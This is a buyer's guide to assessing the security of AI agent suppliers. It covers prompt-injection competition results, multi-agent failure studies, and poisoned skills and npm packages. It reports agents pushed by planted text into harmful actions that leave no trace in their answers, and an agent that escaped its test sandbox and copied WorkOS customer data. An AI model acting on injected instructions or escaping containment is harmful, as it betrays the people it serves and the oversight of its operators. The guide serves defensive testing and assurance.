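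Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact in their review of 30 agents. Information was missing for 66% of these fields for enterprise agents, the type businesses mostly buy, and 44% for chat agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and documented testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The other four may include partial cases like HubSpot's Breeze, which a security firm tried to break into, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

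A supplier that publishes no test results may still have tested its agent and share the results only with customers who ask. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as the invoice reader, and its sample favours large or well-known developers.

A supplier may answer a request for safety evidence with a document about the model inside its agent. Only four agents in the Index had a system card (a published report on risks and tests) for the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation of the model alone can give buyers false assurance, because much of an agent's risky behaviour comes from its planning, tools and memory. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has the same limit, because the campaign group assesses model companies. It praises OpenAI's external testing and criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause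 development. Such assessments help the manufacturer judge the model company, a fourth party, but they don't cover the software that the start-up built around the model.

### Outside tests and the record of faults

A good test report names the version, lists what the testers tried and includes the failures. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* gives a recent example. FIOR sells a gateway that checks agents' permissions before they act. FIOR says the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The published report lists no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. A buyer would still need to check whether the 72 claims cover the protection it wants, and ask what has changed since version 26.2.

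Test results for agents also need more caution than those for ordinary software. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce the conditions of real use.

A supplier's record of handling faults shows how it behaved when honesty was inconvenient. All complex software has faults, so a supplier that reports none may be lucky, inattentive or silent. The manufacturer can ask the start-up to describe a past fault, including when it was found, when the start-up told customers and when it released the fix. The manufacturer should then check the account with another customer and, if an outside researcher found the fault, with that researcher. Staufer and colleagues found that developers of 18 of the 30 agents ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults, or another reporting programme. Having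 such a programme doesn't show how quickly a supplier acts on reports. The main difficulty is that young suppliers have short records, but a start-up with no past incidents can at least show a written procedure for handling them and the notes from a rehearsal.

### Turning the evidence into a score

Suppose the manufacturer is also considering a rival start-up with a cheaper invoice reader. It scores both suppliers on six practices, using a scale from 0 to 3:

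- 0: there is no evidence, or there is evidence that the supplier fails to do it.
- 1: the supplier says it does it.
- 2: documents or an audit show that the company does it.
- 3: recent outside evidence shows it for the product the manufacturer would use.

| Practice | Rival | Current start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development | 3 | 2 |
| Limiting staff access to customer data | 3 | 2 |
| Testing for faults specific to agents | 2 | 1 |
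| Repairing faults | 2 | 2 |
| Checking its own suppliers | 2 | 1 |
| Reporting incidents to customers | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **1.8** |
| **Minimum** | **0** | **1** |

The rival scores 0 on the last practice because it told no one about faults that had exposed two customers' invoices. It repaired the faults each time, and the customers found out for themselves.

The rival's strengths elsewhere can't make up for its silence about incidents, even though it has the higher average score. Secure development makes a breach less likely, but if one happened and the rival didn't report it, the manufacturer would leave the reader connected to its mailbox and keep paying the invoices the reader extracts. Giving incident reporting double weight lowers the rival's average only to 1.7, which would still clear a pass mark of 1.5. It is also unclear what the average measures, because the step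 from 1 to 2 needn't represent the same gain in security as the step from 2 to 3.

A minimum rule takes a supplier's lowest score as its overall score. This catches the rival's silence, but a supplier with 0 on all six practices would get the same result as the rival, and a single careless score can decide the outcome. A reasonable compromise is to set a floor for each practice and use the average only to compare suppliers that clear every floor. The manufacturer might require at least 1 on everything and at least 2 on repairing faults and reporting incidents, since it can do little to replace either. The current start-up would pass, but the rival would fail even if it promised to do better, because a promise would raise its 0 only to 1.

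It also helps to distinguish missing information from confirmed absence, as the Index does. The manufacturer could write "0?" where the supplier hasn't answered, because an email may settle the matter, whereas a known failure needs a change in practice. Two reviewers should score separately and discuss any differences. There seems to be no published study of whether scores like these predict breaches, so the floors are a matter of judgement.

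### Whether grading favours large suppliers

Critics of grading can argue that it rewards size, because large companies can pay for auditors and for staff to answer questionnaires. Attackers breach these companies anyway, so a high grade gives the buyer false comfort.

The Index offers some support for this. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most extensively on safety, and all four have products among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, is one of those eight agents. This doesn't show that large suppliers are less secure, because their products have more users and attract more researchers, and a small supplier's faults may go unreported. Reliable breach rates by supplier size would help settle the matter, but none seem to exist.

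People usually defend grading suppliers on the grounds that time for reviews is limited, which is a good reason to use grades to decide where to look first. If the manufacturer's security analyst has ten days a year to review 40 suppliers, an equal split gives each of them a quarter of a day, which is too little to find anything subtle. Grades let her deal quickly with suppliers whose products can do little harm and spend several days on a doubtful one. But critics are right that a supplier's good score doesn't justify ending the scrutiny of a powerful agent.

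The manufacturer can reduce the bias by scoring what suppliers do and giving no points for the certificate itself. A small company can tell customers about a fault within a day at little cost. A start-up that can't afford a certificate could let the analyst watch a test or inspect its logs. Some young companies manage a formal assessment. FIOR was founded in 2025, and its chief executive said its assessment took less than six months.

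### Classing agents by autonomy

How much evidence to demand also depends on what the agent may do on its own. The Infosecurity Magazine article proposes three classes, which apply to the manufacturer's agents as follows.

| Class | What the agent does | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads data but cannot change it | The invoice reader |
| Suggest, then act | Proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it | The bank-details agent, if staff confirm each change by telephone |
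| Act | Makes changes without approval | The purchasing agent, and the bank-details agent as it works now |

For agents that act, the piece recommends narrowly defined service accounts, logs that reveal tampering, a documented way for a person to stop the agent, and a procedure for undoing its changes. A buyer shouldn't assume the product includes all of these. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that could work autonomously had none, and on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

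The piece describes read-only agents as secure for monitoring, reporting and analysis. This understates the risk from the invoice reader, which makes no changes itself but supplies information to two agents that do. A safer rule is to give each agent the same class as the most autonomous agent that relies on its output, which would put the invoice reader in the "act" class. The middle class also depends on the quality of the approval, so a click on the agent's own summary shouldn't count as approval in the way the telephone check does.

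One product can belong to several classes. The Index uses a finer scale of five levels, from a user who directs the work to one who only observes. It places ChatGPT Agent between levels 2 and 4. HubSpot's agents are between levels 1 and 3 while someone is designing them, but at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers. The manufacturer should class each agent according to its configuration and recheck the class whenever a setting changes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents little autonomy at first, extending it when evaluations support doing so, and withdrawing it after failures.

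The parts supplier's sales agent doesn't fit the scheme, because the manufacturer doesn't control what that agent may do. Among the agents the manufacturer does control, the analyst should spend the first few days on the bank-details agent, because it can change where the money goes without anyone's approval. It should come first even though its vendor may well have the best certificates of any supplier on the list.

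## Testing an agent before it is admitted

A supplier's test report describes the agent in the supplier's own set-up. The manufacturer needs to know what the agent will do with its mailbox, its supplier records and its other agents, and it can learn some of this by testing before it connects anything. A sensible order is:

1. Test the agent alone, in an isolated copy of the systems it will use.
2. Add the agents it will meet.
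3. Introduce a fault at each handoff, such as a missing amount or a duplicated message.
4. Treat one agent as compromised and see how far the damage spreads.

Each stage takes more work to set up than the one before, so finding simple faults early saves work. The order also makes faults easier to locate. If the invoice reader misreads amounts when tested alone, nobody needs to look for the cause in the purchasing agent.

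### The agent on its own

For the invoice reader, the isolated copy could have a new mailbox, invented supplier records and a dummy payment system that records approvals without moving money. It should contain no real passwords and have no connection to the live systems. The security analyst first tests the reader on ordinary work, perhaps 200 old invoices with the names and account numbers changed, because a reader that often gets amounts wrong isn't worth testing against attacks. She then sends it hostile emails.

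The copy can't be complete, because the reader runs on the start-up's servers. The manufacturer needs a separate test account and the start-up's written permission, since a hostile email to the reader is also an attack on the start-up's service.

The analyst can't see inside the product, but she can choose what goes in, record what comes out and repeat the same email to see whether the result varies. With two test accounts, she can check whether one customer's invoices appear in another's results. She can't read the start-up's instructions to the model, confirm which model is answering or check that the test account runs the same version as the live service. If an attack fails, she can't tell whether the model ignored it or a separate filter removed it, and the start-up could later change that filter.

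ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Realistic names and amounts make a test harder for an agent to recognise, but the analyst still can't rule out that the agent recognised the test and behaved differently.

### What 300 clean results show

Suppose the analyst sends 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1% and is lower for any higher p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.

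An attacker can try more than once. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 clean results can't show that. The rate per try would have to be about 0.05% to hold an attacker with 100 tries to a 5% chance of success, and the analyst would need about 5,800 clean results to support that claim.

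The tries also have to be independent. If the analyst makes 300 emails by changing the names in 30 templates, she may learn little more than she would from 30 tries, for which the upper bound is nearly 10%.

### What large competitions found

Few buyers can write thousands of varied attacks, but public competitions can collect them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. In each of 44 scenarios, the agent had simulated tools and participants tried to make it commit a specific violation, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. They could write to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. Automated judges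 scored the results, and human experts heard appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario it faced. Zou and colleagues report higher success rates per user session, at 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for planted text. Planted text is the greater concern for the invoice reader, because its job is to read outsiders' emails.

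Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. A single attempt per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so they were much stronger than an average hostile email. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

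Those models are now old, and some newer ones resist much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that used only planted text. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Because the agent's final answer may show no sign of a successful attack, the analyst should judge each test by what changed in the records and the dummy payment system and disregard the agent's own summary.

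Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not, but they were limited to a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often real attacks succeed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

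According to TechFeed, a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks has replaced the attacks that Zou and colleagues collected, because Claude models had nearly reached the top score on them. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results Anthropic published in July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and was reporting on its own model, so a buyer should want independent confirmation. The tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still a good reason to find out which model the start-up uses.

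A good test result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The manufacturer should therefore test the invoice reader with the settings and tools it will actually have.

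An agent that passes every test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations such an agent will meet, the upper bound on the share in which an attack would succeed would be about 2.3%. The sample isn't random, because it includes only scenarios that someone thought of.

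### Why attackers don't have a fixed success rate

The calculation for 300 emails assumes that every try has the same chance of success. That assumption can be badly wrong, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show.

| Attempts | Expected at a fixed 4.7% per try | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
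| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Here the fixed rate overstates the danger, probably because attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Extra attempts therefore achieve less once the easy scenarios have been broken.

A test can understate the risk from an adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and changes the next attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace for most of the time, but the pace jumped for several models, apparently when someone found a method that worked and others reused it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has needed hundreds of tries to find a working email may therefore have an even chance of success when sending it again. Dziemian and colleagues also cite research in which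 adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

The manufacturer may not see the failed attempts. A fraudster could subscribe to the start-up's invoice reader, practise on it for a month and then send the manufacturer one email. Limiting the number of emails from each sender would not stop this. Practising on a different product may also help the fraudster. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

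A better measure would be the share of scenarios in which the agent resists a determined attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) counts a scenario only if none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds. Its automated attacker consists of eight teams of two agents, with up to 20 attempts per agent, or 320 in all. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so the Gemini results apply to the models alone rather than to finished products.

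The manufacturer could ask a testing firm to report its results in the same form. "27 of 30 scenarios survived 150 adaptive attempts" is more informative than "no successful attack in 300 emails", provided the report also describes the attacker. The result still depends on that attacker's skill, and a more skilled attacker may appear next year.

### Why agents that pass separately can fail together

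Suppose the invoice reader passes a test of whether it accurately reports what an email says, including any change of bank, and the bank-details agent passes a test of whether it updates a record when a change is reported. Together they would still let the $8,000 fraud through, because neither test requires checking whether the change is genuine.

Reid and colleagues describe this as a failure that cannot be broken down agent by agent, so combining separate test results will not reveal it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that closely connected components can fail because of unnoticed incompatibilities.

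A second agent may also be a weaker check on the first than it appears if both run on the same model. Zou and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models from the same developer. Two agents that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 0.01% if their errors were independent, but up to 1% if they made the same mistakes.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of agents failing when they deal with others. The team used the open-source software OpenClaw to set up six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, chat and persistent memory, and could run commands on their own isolated machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The team found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper presents 11 case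 studies.

In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a rulebook for a chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The outsider could still edit the rulebook, and later added rules that led the agent to remove people from the server and try to get other agents to shut down. The agent also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A test on the first day would have found the rulebook harmless because the outsider had not yet added those rules.

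In another case, a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that model providers usually charge for. This exchange could not have happened with only one agent running.

An agent refused several researchers who posed as its owner. One had changed a display name to match the owner's, but the agent noticed that the account number was different. The same trick worked in a new private chat, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, and the agent then deleted its own memory files on request. Some tests should therefore begin in a fresh conversation or through a different channel.

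Putting agents together didn't always make matters worse. In one exchange, an agent flagged a researcher's requests to another agent as possible manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they didn't estimate how often. Their agents were far less restricted than most business products and could use the command line freely and rewrite their own instructions. The invoice reader can do neither, so it can't fail in all the same ways. The cases are most useful to the manufacturer as a list of things to try when testing it.

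### What joint tests cost and how much they prove

If a test of the reader alone takes one minute, the analyst can run 300 in five hours. A joint test, in which an email passes through three agents and she then checks the records, might take 20 minutes, so she could run only 15 in the same time. The joint test is more realistic, but it leaves her much less certain about the failure rate, because 15 clean results give an upper bound of about 18%.

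The number of combinations to test also grows with each agent and setting. If each of the manufacturer's three agents has two settings worth testing, there are eight combinations, and an update from any supplier makes some of the results out of date. The parts supplier probably won't lend its sales agent for hostile tests, so the analyst has to use a stand-in that behaves as she imagines the real one would. A week of testing also can't reproduce the memory an agent builds up over a year.

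For these reasons, joint tests are better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. The analyst could start with the paths that lead to the payment system and choose a few cases for each.

### Faults at the handoffs

Handoffs can also go wrong without an attacker. In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a small coordination fault overloads a group of agents, some start producing made-up results, and agents further along accept these as true. The analyst can deliberately introduce faults to see whether the manufacturer's agents would do the same. She needs a way to alter the messages between them, such as a small program placed between the agents. Before each test, she should write down what result would be acceptable.

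| Handoff | Fault | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader to purchasing agent | The same invoice arrives twice | One payment |
| Invoice reader to purchasing agent | The amount is missing | The agent holds the invoice and doesn't guess |
| Invoice reader to purchasing agent | An $800 invoice arrives as $8,000 | The agent compares it with the order and stops |
| Invoice reader to bank-details agent | The report names an unknown supplier | No new record |
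| Supplier records to payment system | The account number changes after approval | The payment waits for a person |

The $8,000 case is worth including because the wrong amount is still below the purchasing agent's $10,000 limit, so the agent will pay it if it relies on the limit alone. The bank-details agent is harder to test because it is embedded in another company's product, and the manufacturer may be unable to intercept its messages. The analyst can still produce some of the faults from outside, for example by emailing the same invoice twice.

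### Treating one agent as compromised

For the last stage, the analyst can impersonate the invoice reader instead of breaking into it. In the isolated copy, she disconnects the reader and sends the bank-details agent messages in the same format and from the same account. One false report of a change of bank is enough to show whether the agent will edit the record. At the manufacturer, the agent would edit it, a weakness that 300 emails to the reader might not have revealed.

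This test works because the analyst assumes that an attack on the reader has succeeded and looks only at what follows, so she doesn't need to know how likely such an attack is to succeed. It is especially useful when she can't see inside the product. Reid and colleagues use the term "assurance activity" for a check on whether controls work, rather than whether the agents are reliable. If the manufacturer starts confirming each change of bank details by telephone, she can send the false report again and see whether the record stays unchanged until someone has made the call.

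She should then repeat the exercise with each of the other agents, including the parts supplier's sales agent, whose quotes she can imitate. The main limit is that a real attacker might send a message she never thought of.

### The tester is also a supplier

The manufacturer may hire a firm to run the attacks, and such firms increasingly use agents of their own. An agent built to break into systems can do real damage if it escapes the test environment. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* describes an agent that escaped its isolated environment while a security researcher was measuring its hacking ability. The agent reached an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies and had no part in the test.

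The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. The records included customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with excerpts from sales and support conversations. WorkOS had to notify its customers, and an independent forensics firm checked the findings. After WorkOS announced the breach, the researcher came forward and confirmed that they had deleted the data without sharing it.

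The test environment failed to contain the agent, but WorkOS also lists four weaknesses of its own, which the agent exploited without a malicious operator. The tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable credential meant for developers, and didn't limit the number of requests, and the company's monitoring took five days to reveal the intrusion.

A testing firm deserves the same scrutiny as any other supplier whose agent could do harm. The manufacturer should ask how the firm blocks outgoing connections, who watches the agent while it runs and how quickly that person can stop it. Before the test attacks begin, the manufacturer can also check the block by having a harmless program inside the test environment try to reach an outside website and one of the manufacturer's live systems. If either connection works, the test shouldn't start.

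## Checking the components and updates an agent brings with it

A test shows how an agent behaved on the day it was tested. The invoice reader could behave differently a week later, even if the start-up hadn't changed its code, because it depends on parts that other people write and update. The manufacturer needs to know what those parts are and have a way to notice when one changes.

### What an agent loads

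Besides its model, an agent may load:

- code packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public registries such as npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language
- tool connectors, often MCP servers, which let the agent use an outside system such as email
- skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular job
- prompt templates, which are stored text that the agent's software adds to what the model reads

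An attacker can replace a genuine component, imitate it or poison something inside it.

| Component | Replacing it | Imitating it | Poisoning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pointing the agent at a different model | Publishing a model file under a similar name | Tampering with the training data |
| Code package | Publishing a bad release from the real account | Publishing under a misspelt name | Corrupting a smaller package that it uses |
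| Tool connector | Taking over the server behind it | Using a known company's name | Hiding an instruction in a tool's description |
| Skill | Taking over an abandoned account that hosts it | Copying a popular skill | Adding a harmful step to its instructions |
| Prompt template | Editing the stored text | Sharing a doctored copy as the original | Tampering with the data that fills its blanks |

Some components arrive only while the agent is running. An agent normally requests an MCP server's list of tools when it connects, so the list can differ from the one a reviewer saw. Skills also load in stages. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent first reads a short summary of each skill, fetches the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the scripts only if it needs them. The user usually approves all of this at once. The paper calls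 the difference between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". It cites a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill described as making animated images could silently download ransomware.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, published a top ten for agents in December 2025. Its fourth entry is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, connects this entry with MCP and A2A, where attackers can poison components at run time, and gives an attack involving GitHub's MCP server as an example. An inspection before installation can't cover components the agent fetches later. Chen and colleagues also point to research on poisoned tool descriptions and on manifests (files that declare what a component contains)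 that can change after approval.

### The postmark-mcp connector

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 a developer unconnected to Postmark published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the service. Koi, a company that sells software for detecting malicious packages, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The agents got no sign of this, because each email still reached its recipient and the tool reported success.

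The developer had apparently copied the rest of the code from Postmark's genuine connector, which was public on GitHub. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own connector on npm. A background check might not have helped much because, according to Koi, the developer used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

Koi guesses that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the server, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads, so the number of victims may have been much smaller. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from computers that already had it.

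### Malicious skills in the OpenClaw marketplace

ClawHub is a public marketplace for skills that work with OpenClaw, the open-source agent software. Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. By 16 February 2026 the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, a little under 8%.

Of the first 341, 335 seem to have come from one campaign. Their documentation looked professional and told the user to install a helper program before using the skill. The program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Two of the remaining skills did the search they promised, but they contained a back door that opened only during normal use. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider. A business might well have installed some of the fakes, since 17 of them offered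 to connect an agent to Google's email, calendar and documents.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that one bad skill can do so much damage because nothing separates it from the agent's authority. The skill can act through any account the agent has logged in to.

These counts are a better measure of how often attackers published than of how many methods they had. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that a few large campaigns account for most of them. Their aims, such as stealing credentials and data, were already common in malicious code packages.

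### What each check proves

The simplest check is a list of approved components. A reviewer records the name, publisher and source of each component they accept, and the company's software blocks everything else. A listing shows only that someone accepted the component once. The list would still have kept out postmark-mcp if the reviewer had looked for the connector in Postmark's own documentation, but a reviewer who searched npm for "postmark" might have approved the impostor.

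Pinning makes an installer fetch only the version that the reviewer approved. Without a pin, it may fetch the newest release each time. The pin should also cover the packages that each package depends on. Programmers usually do this with a "lock file" that records every version. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have kept its emails private, although it would still have been relying on an impostor package.

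On some systems, a publisher can release different files under the same version number. A link's destination can also change hands. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found 121 skills whose marketplace entries pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have taken over those projects by registering the old account names. Users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times.

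A cryptographic hash deals with both problems because it depends on the contents. It is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter gives a different result. The check has four steps:

1. Calculate the hash of the component when the reviewer approves it.
2. Store the hash where the publisher can't change it.
3. Calculate the hash again before each installation or start.
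4. Refuse to load the component if the two differ.

SHA-256, a common type of hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so nobody has a practical way to make a harmful file that matches the hash of an approved one. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since the review, but a malicious file that the reviewer approved will match too.

A publisher vouches for a file with a digital signature, made by signing the file's hash with a private key. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. The buyer also has to check whose key it is. Koi found that the Mac malware in the ClawHub campaign had a signature of a type that doesn't identify a registered developer.

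Provenance covers the earlier step of how the publisher made the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for provenance records, and its build levels work as follows.

| Build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record |
| 3 | A build service that also keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach |

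The buyer verifies the signature on the record, compares the source and the build service with the ones it expects, and rejects the package if either differs. SLSA (2026) notes that Level 2 already works well against impostors, who can't produce a record from a source they don't control. A buyer that required a record from Postmark's own project would have rejected postmark-mcp at version 1.0.0, long before the package did anything harmful.

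A bill of materials lists what a product contains. A software bill of materials names each package and its version, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and usually the data behind them. The manufacturer could ask the start-up for a new list with every release, look for additions, and compare the entries with a public database of known problems. The start-up might leave something out, and the comparison finds only problems that someone has already reported. One such database, OSV, published its entry for postmark-mcp, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September 2025. ThaiCERT dates the bad version to 17 September, so for nine days the comparison would have missed it. Once the entry appeared, a company with hundreds of products could have searched its lists and known within minutes whether any product included the package.

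### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Shai-Hulud is a series of worms (self-spreading malware) that moved through npm in 2025 and 2026. Snyk, which sells security scanners, counts four waves. The third, in April 2026, was the first to install itself in the settings of an AI coding agent.

The fourth began on 11 May 2026 with TanStack, a maker of free programming tools. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. According to SLSA, the worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the model developer Mistral and from UiPath, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate.

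The attack on TanStack had three stages:

1. An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic process ran the outsider's code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code left tampered files in a cache, a store of files that TanStack's release process later reused.
3. When the release process ran, the tampered files took the temporary credential that identified it and used the credential to publish the malicious packages.

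Each package came with a valid provenance record that correctly named TanStack's source, its build service and its release process. A customer who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted the package.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security firm StepSecurity claimed the records met SLSA's Build Level 3, and Snyk says the same. SLSA accepts that the signatures were valid but says the build service reached only Level 2. Level 3 requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache and that the signing identity is out of reach, and the attackers got past both protections. SLSA has a reputation to defend, but anyone can compare its published requirements with the attack. A valid signature doesn't show which level a build service meets, so a buyer should check that separately.

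A Level 3 service would have blocked this route, but provenance only shows where and how a component was built, not whether its source was sound. In TanStack's case, the harmful code came in through the cache, not the official source. If a careless or dishonest maintainer had approved the same code, a Level 3 service would have packaged it and issued a correct record. The developer of postmark-mcp could also have obtained a correct record for his own version of the source.

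SLSA suggests several further checks. A separate part of its standard covers the source code, including whether someone reviewed a change before it went in. An independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. In TanStack's case, the second build wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so the two results would have differed, provided that untampered builds normally produce identical files. Both release runs that published malicious packages ended with a "failure" status, and SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes.

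Few customers can do all this for every package. SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier do the checks once and publish a signed summary. This saves customers work but requires them to trust another party. The manufacturer's suppliers may use TanStack's packages even if the manufacturer has never heard of TanStack. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says the attack reached it on 11 May. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

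### How many public components are harmful

Several groups have examined large numbers of public skills, and the share they found to be vulnerable or malicious ranges from a fraction of a percent to more than a quarter. Liu and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to look for 14 kinds of weakness. For its report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk looked for critical security issues and then confirmed malicious cases by hand. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 4,287 suspicious skills and counted only those whose behaviour proved malicious. For *MalSkills* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed everything their detector flagged.

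| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one weakness, deliberate or careless | 26.1% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76, or about 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious skills | 157, or about 0.16% |
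| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Confirmed malicious skills | 400, or about 0.3% |

Most of the difference comes from what each study counted. Liu and colleagues count a skill as having a weakness if it installs a package without pinning the version, even if its author meant no harm. They found serious patterns that suggest malice in 5.2% of skills. They also left out skills that had already disappeared from their original locations. If marketplaces and users remove malicious skills sooner than others, the true figures were higher. The marketplace also matters. ClawHub, where Koi found 12%, seems to have been unusually bad in early 2026.

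There is less evidence about MCP servers. Liu and colleagues cite early research that found 7.2% of them vulnerable and 5.5% with poisoned tools.

Automatic scanners raise many false alarms and also miss unsafe skills. When Liu and colleagues checked their scanner against human labels, about 13% of its alarms were wrong, and it missed 17.5% of the vulnerable skills. In *MalSkills*, reviewers could confirm only 400 of 620 alarms. *MalSkillBench* reports that Sentry Skill Scanner caught 98.4% of malicious skills, though about a fifth of its alarms were false, while another tool, Skill Security Scan, caught just 8.7%.

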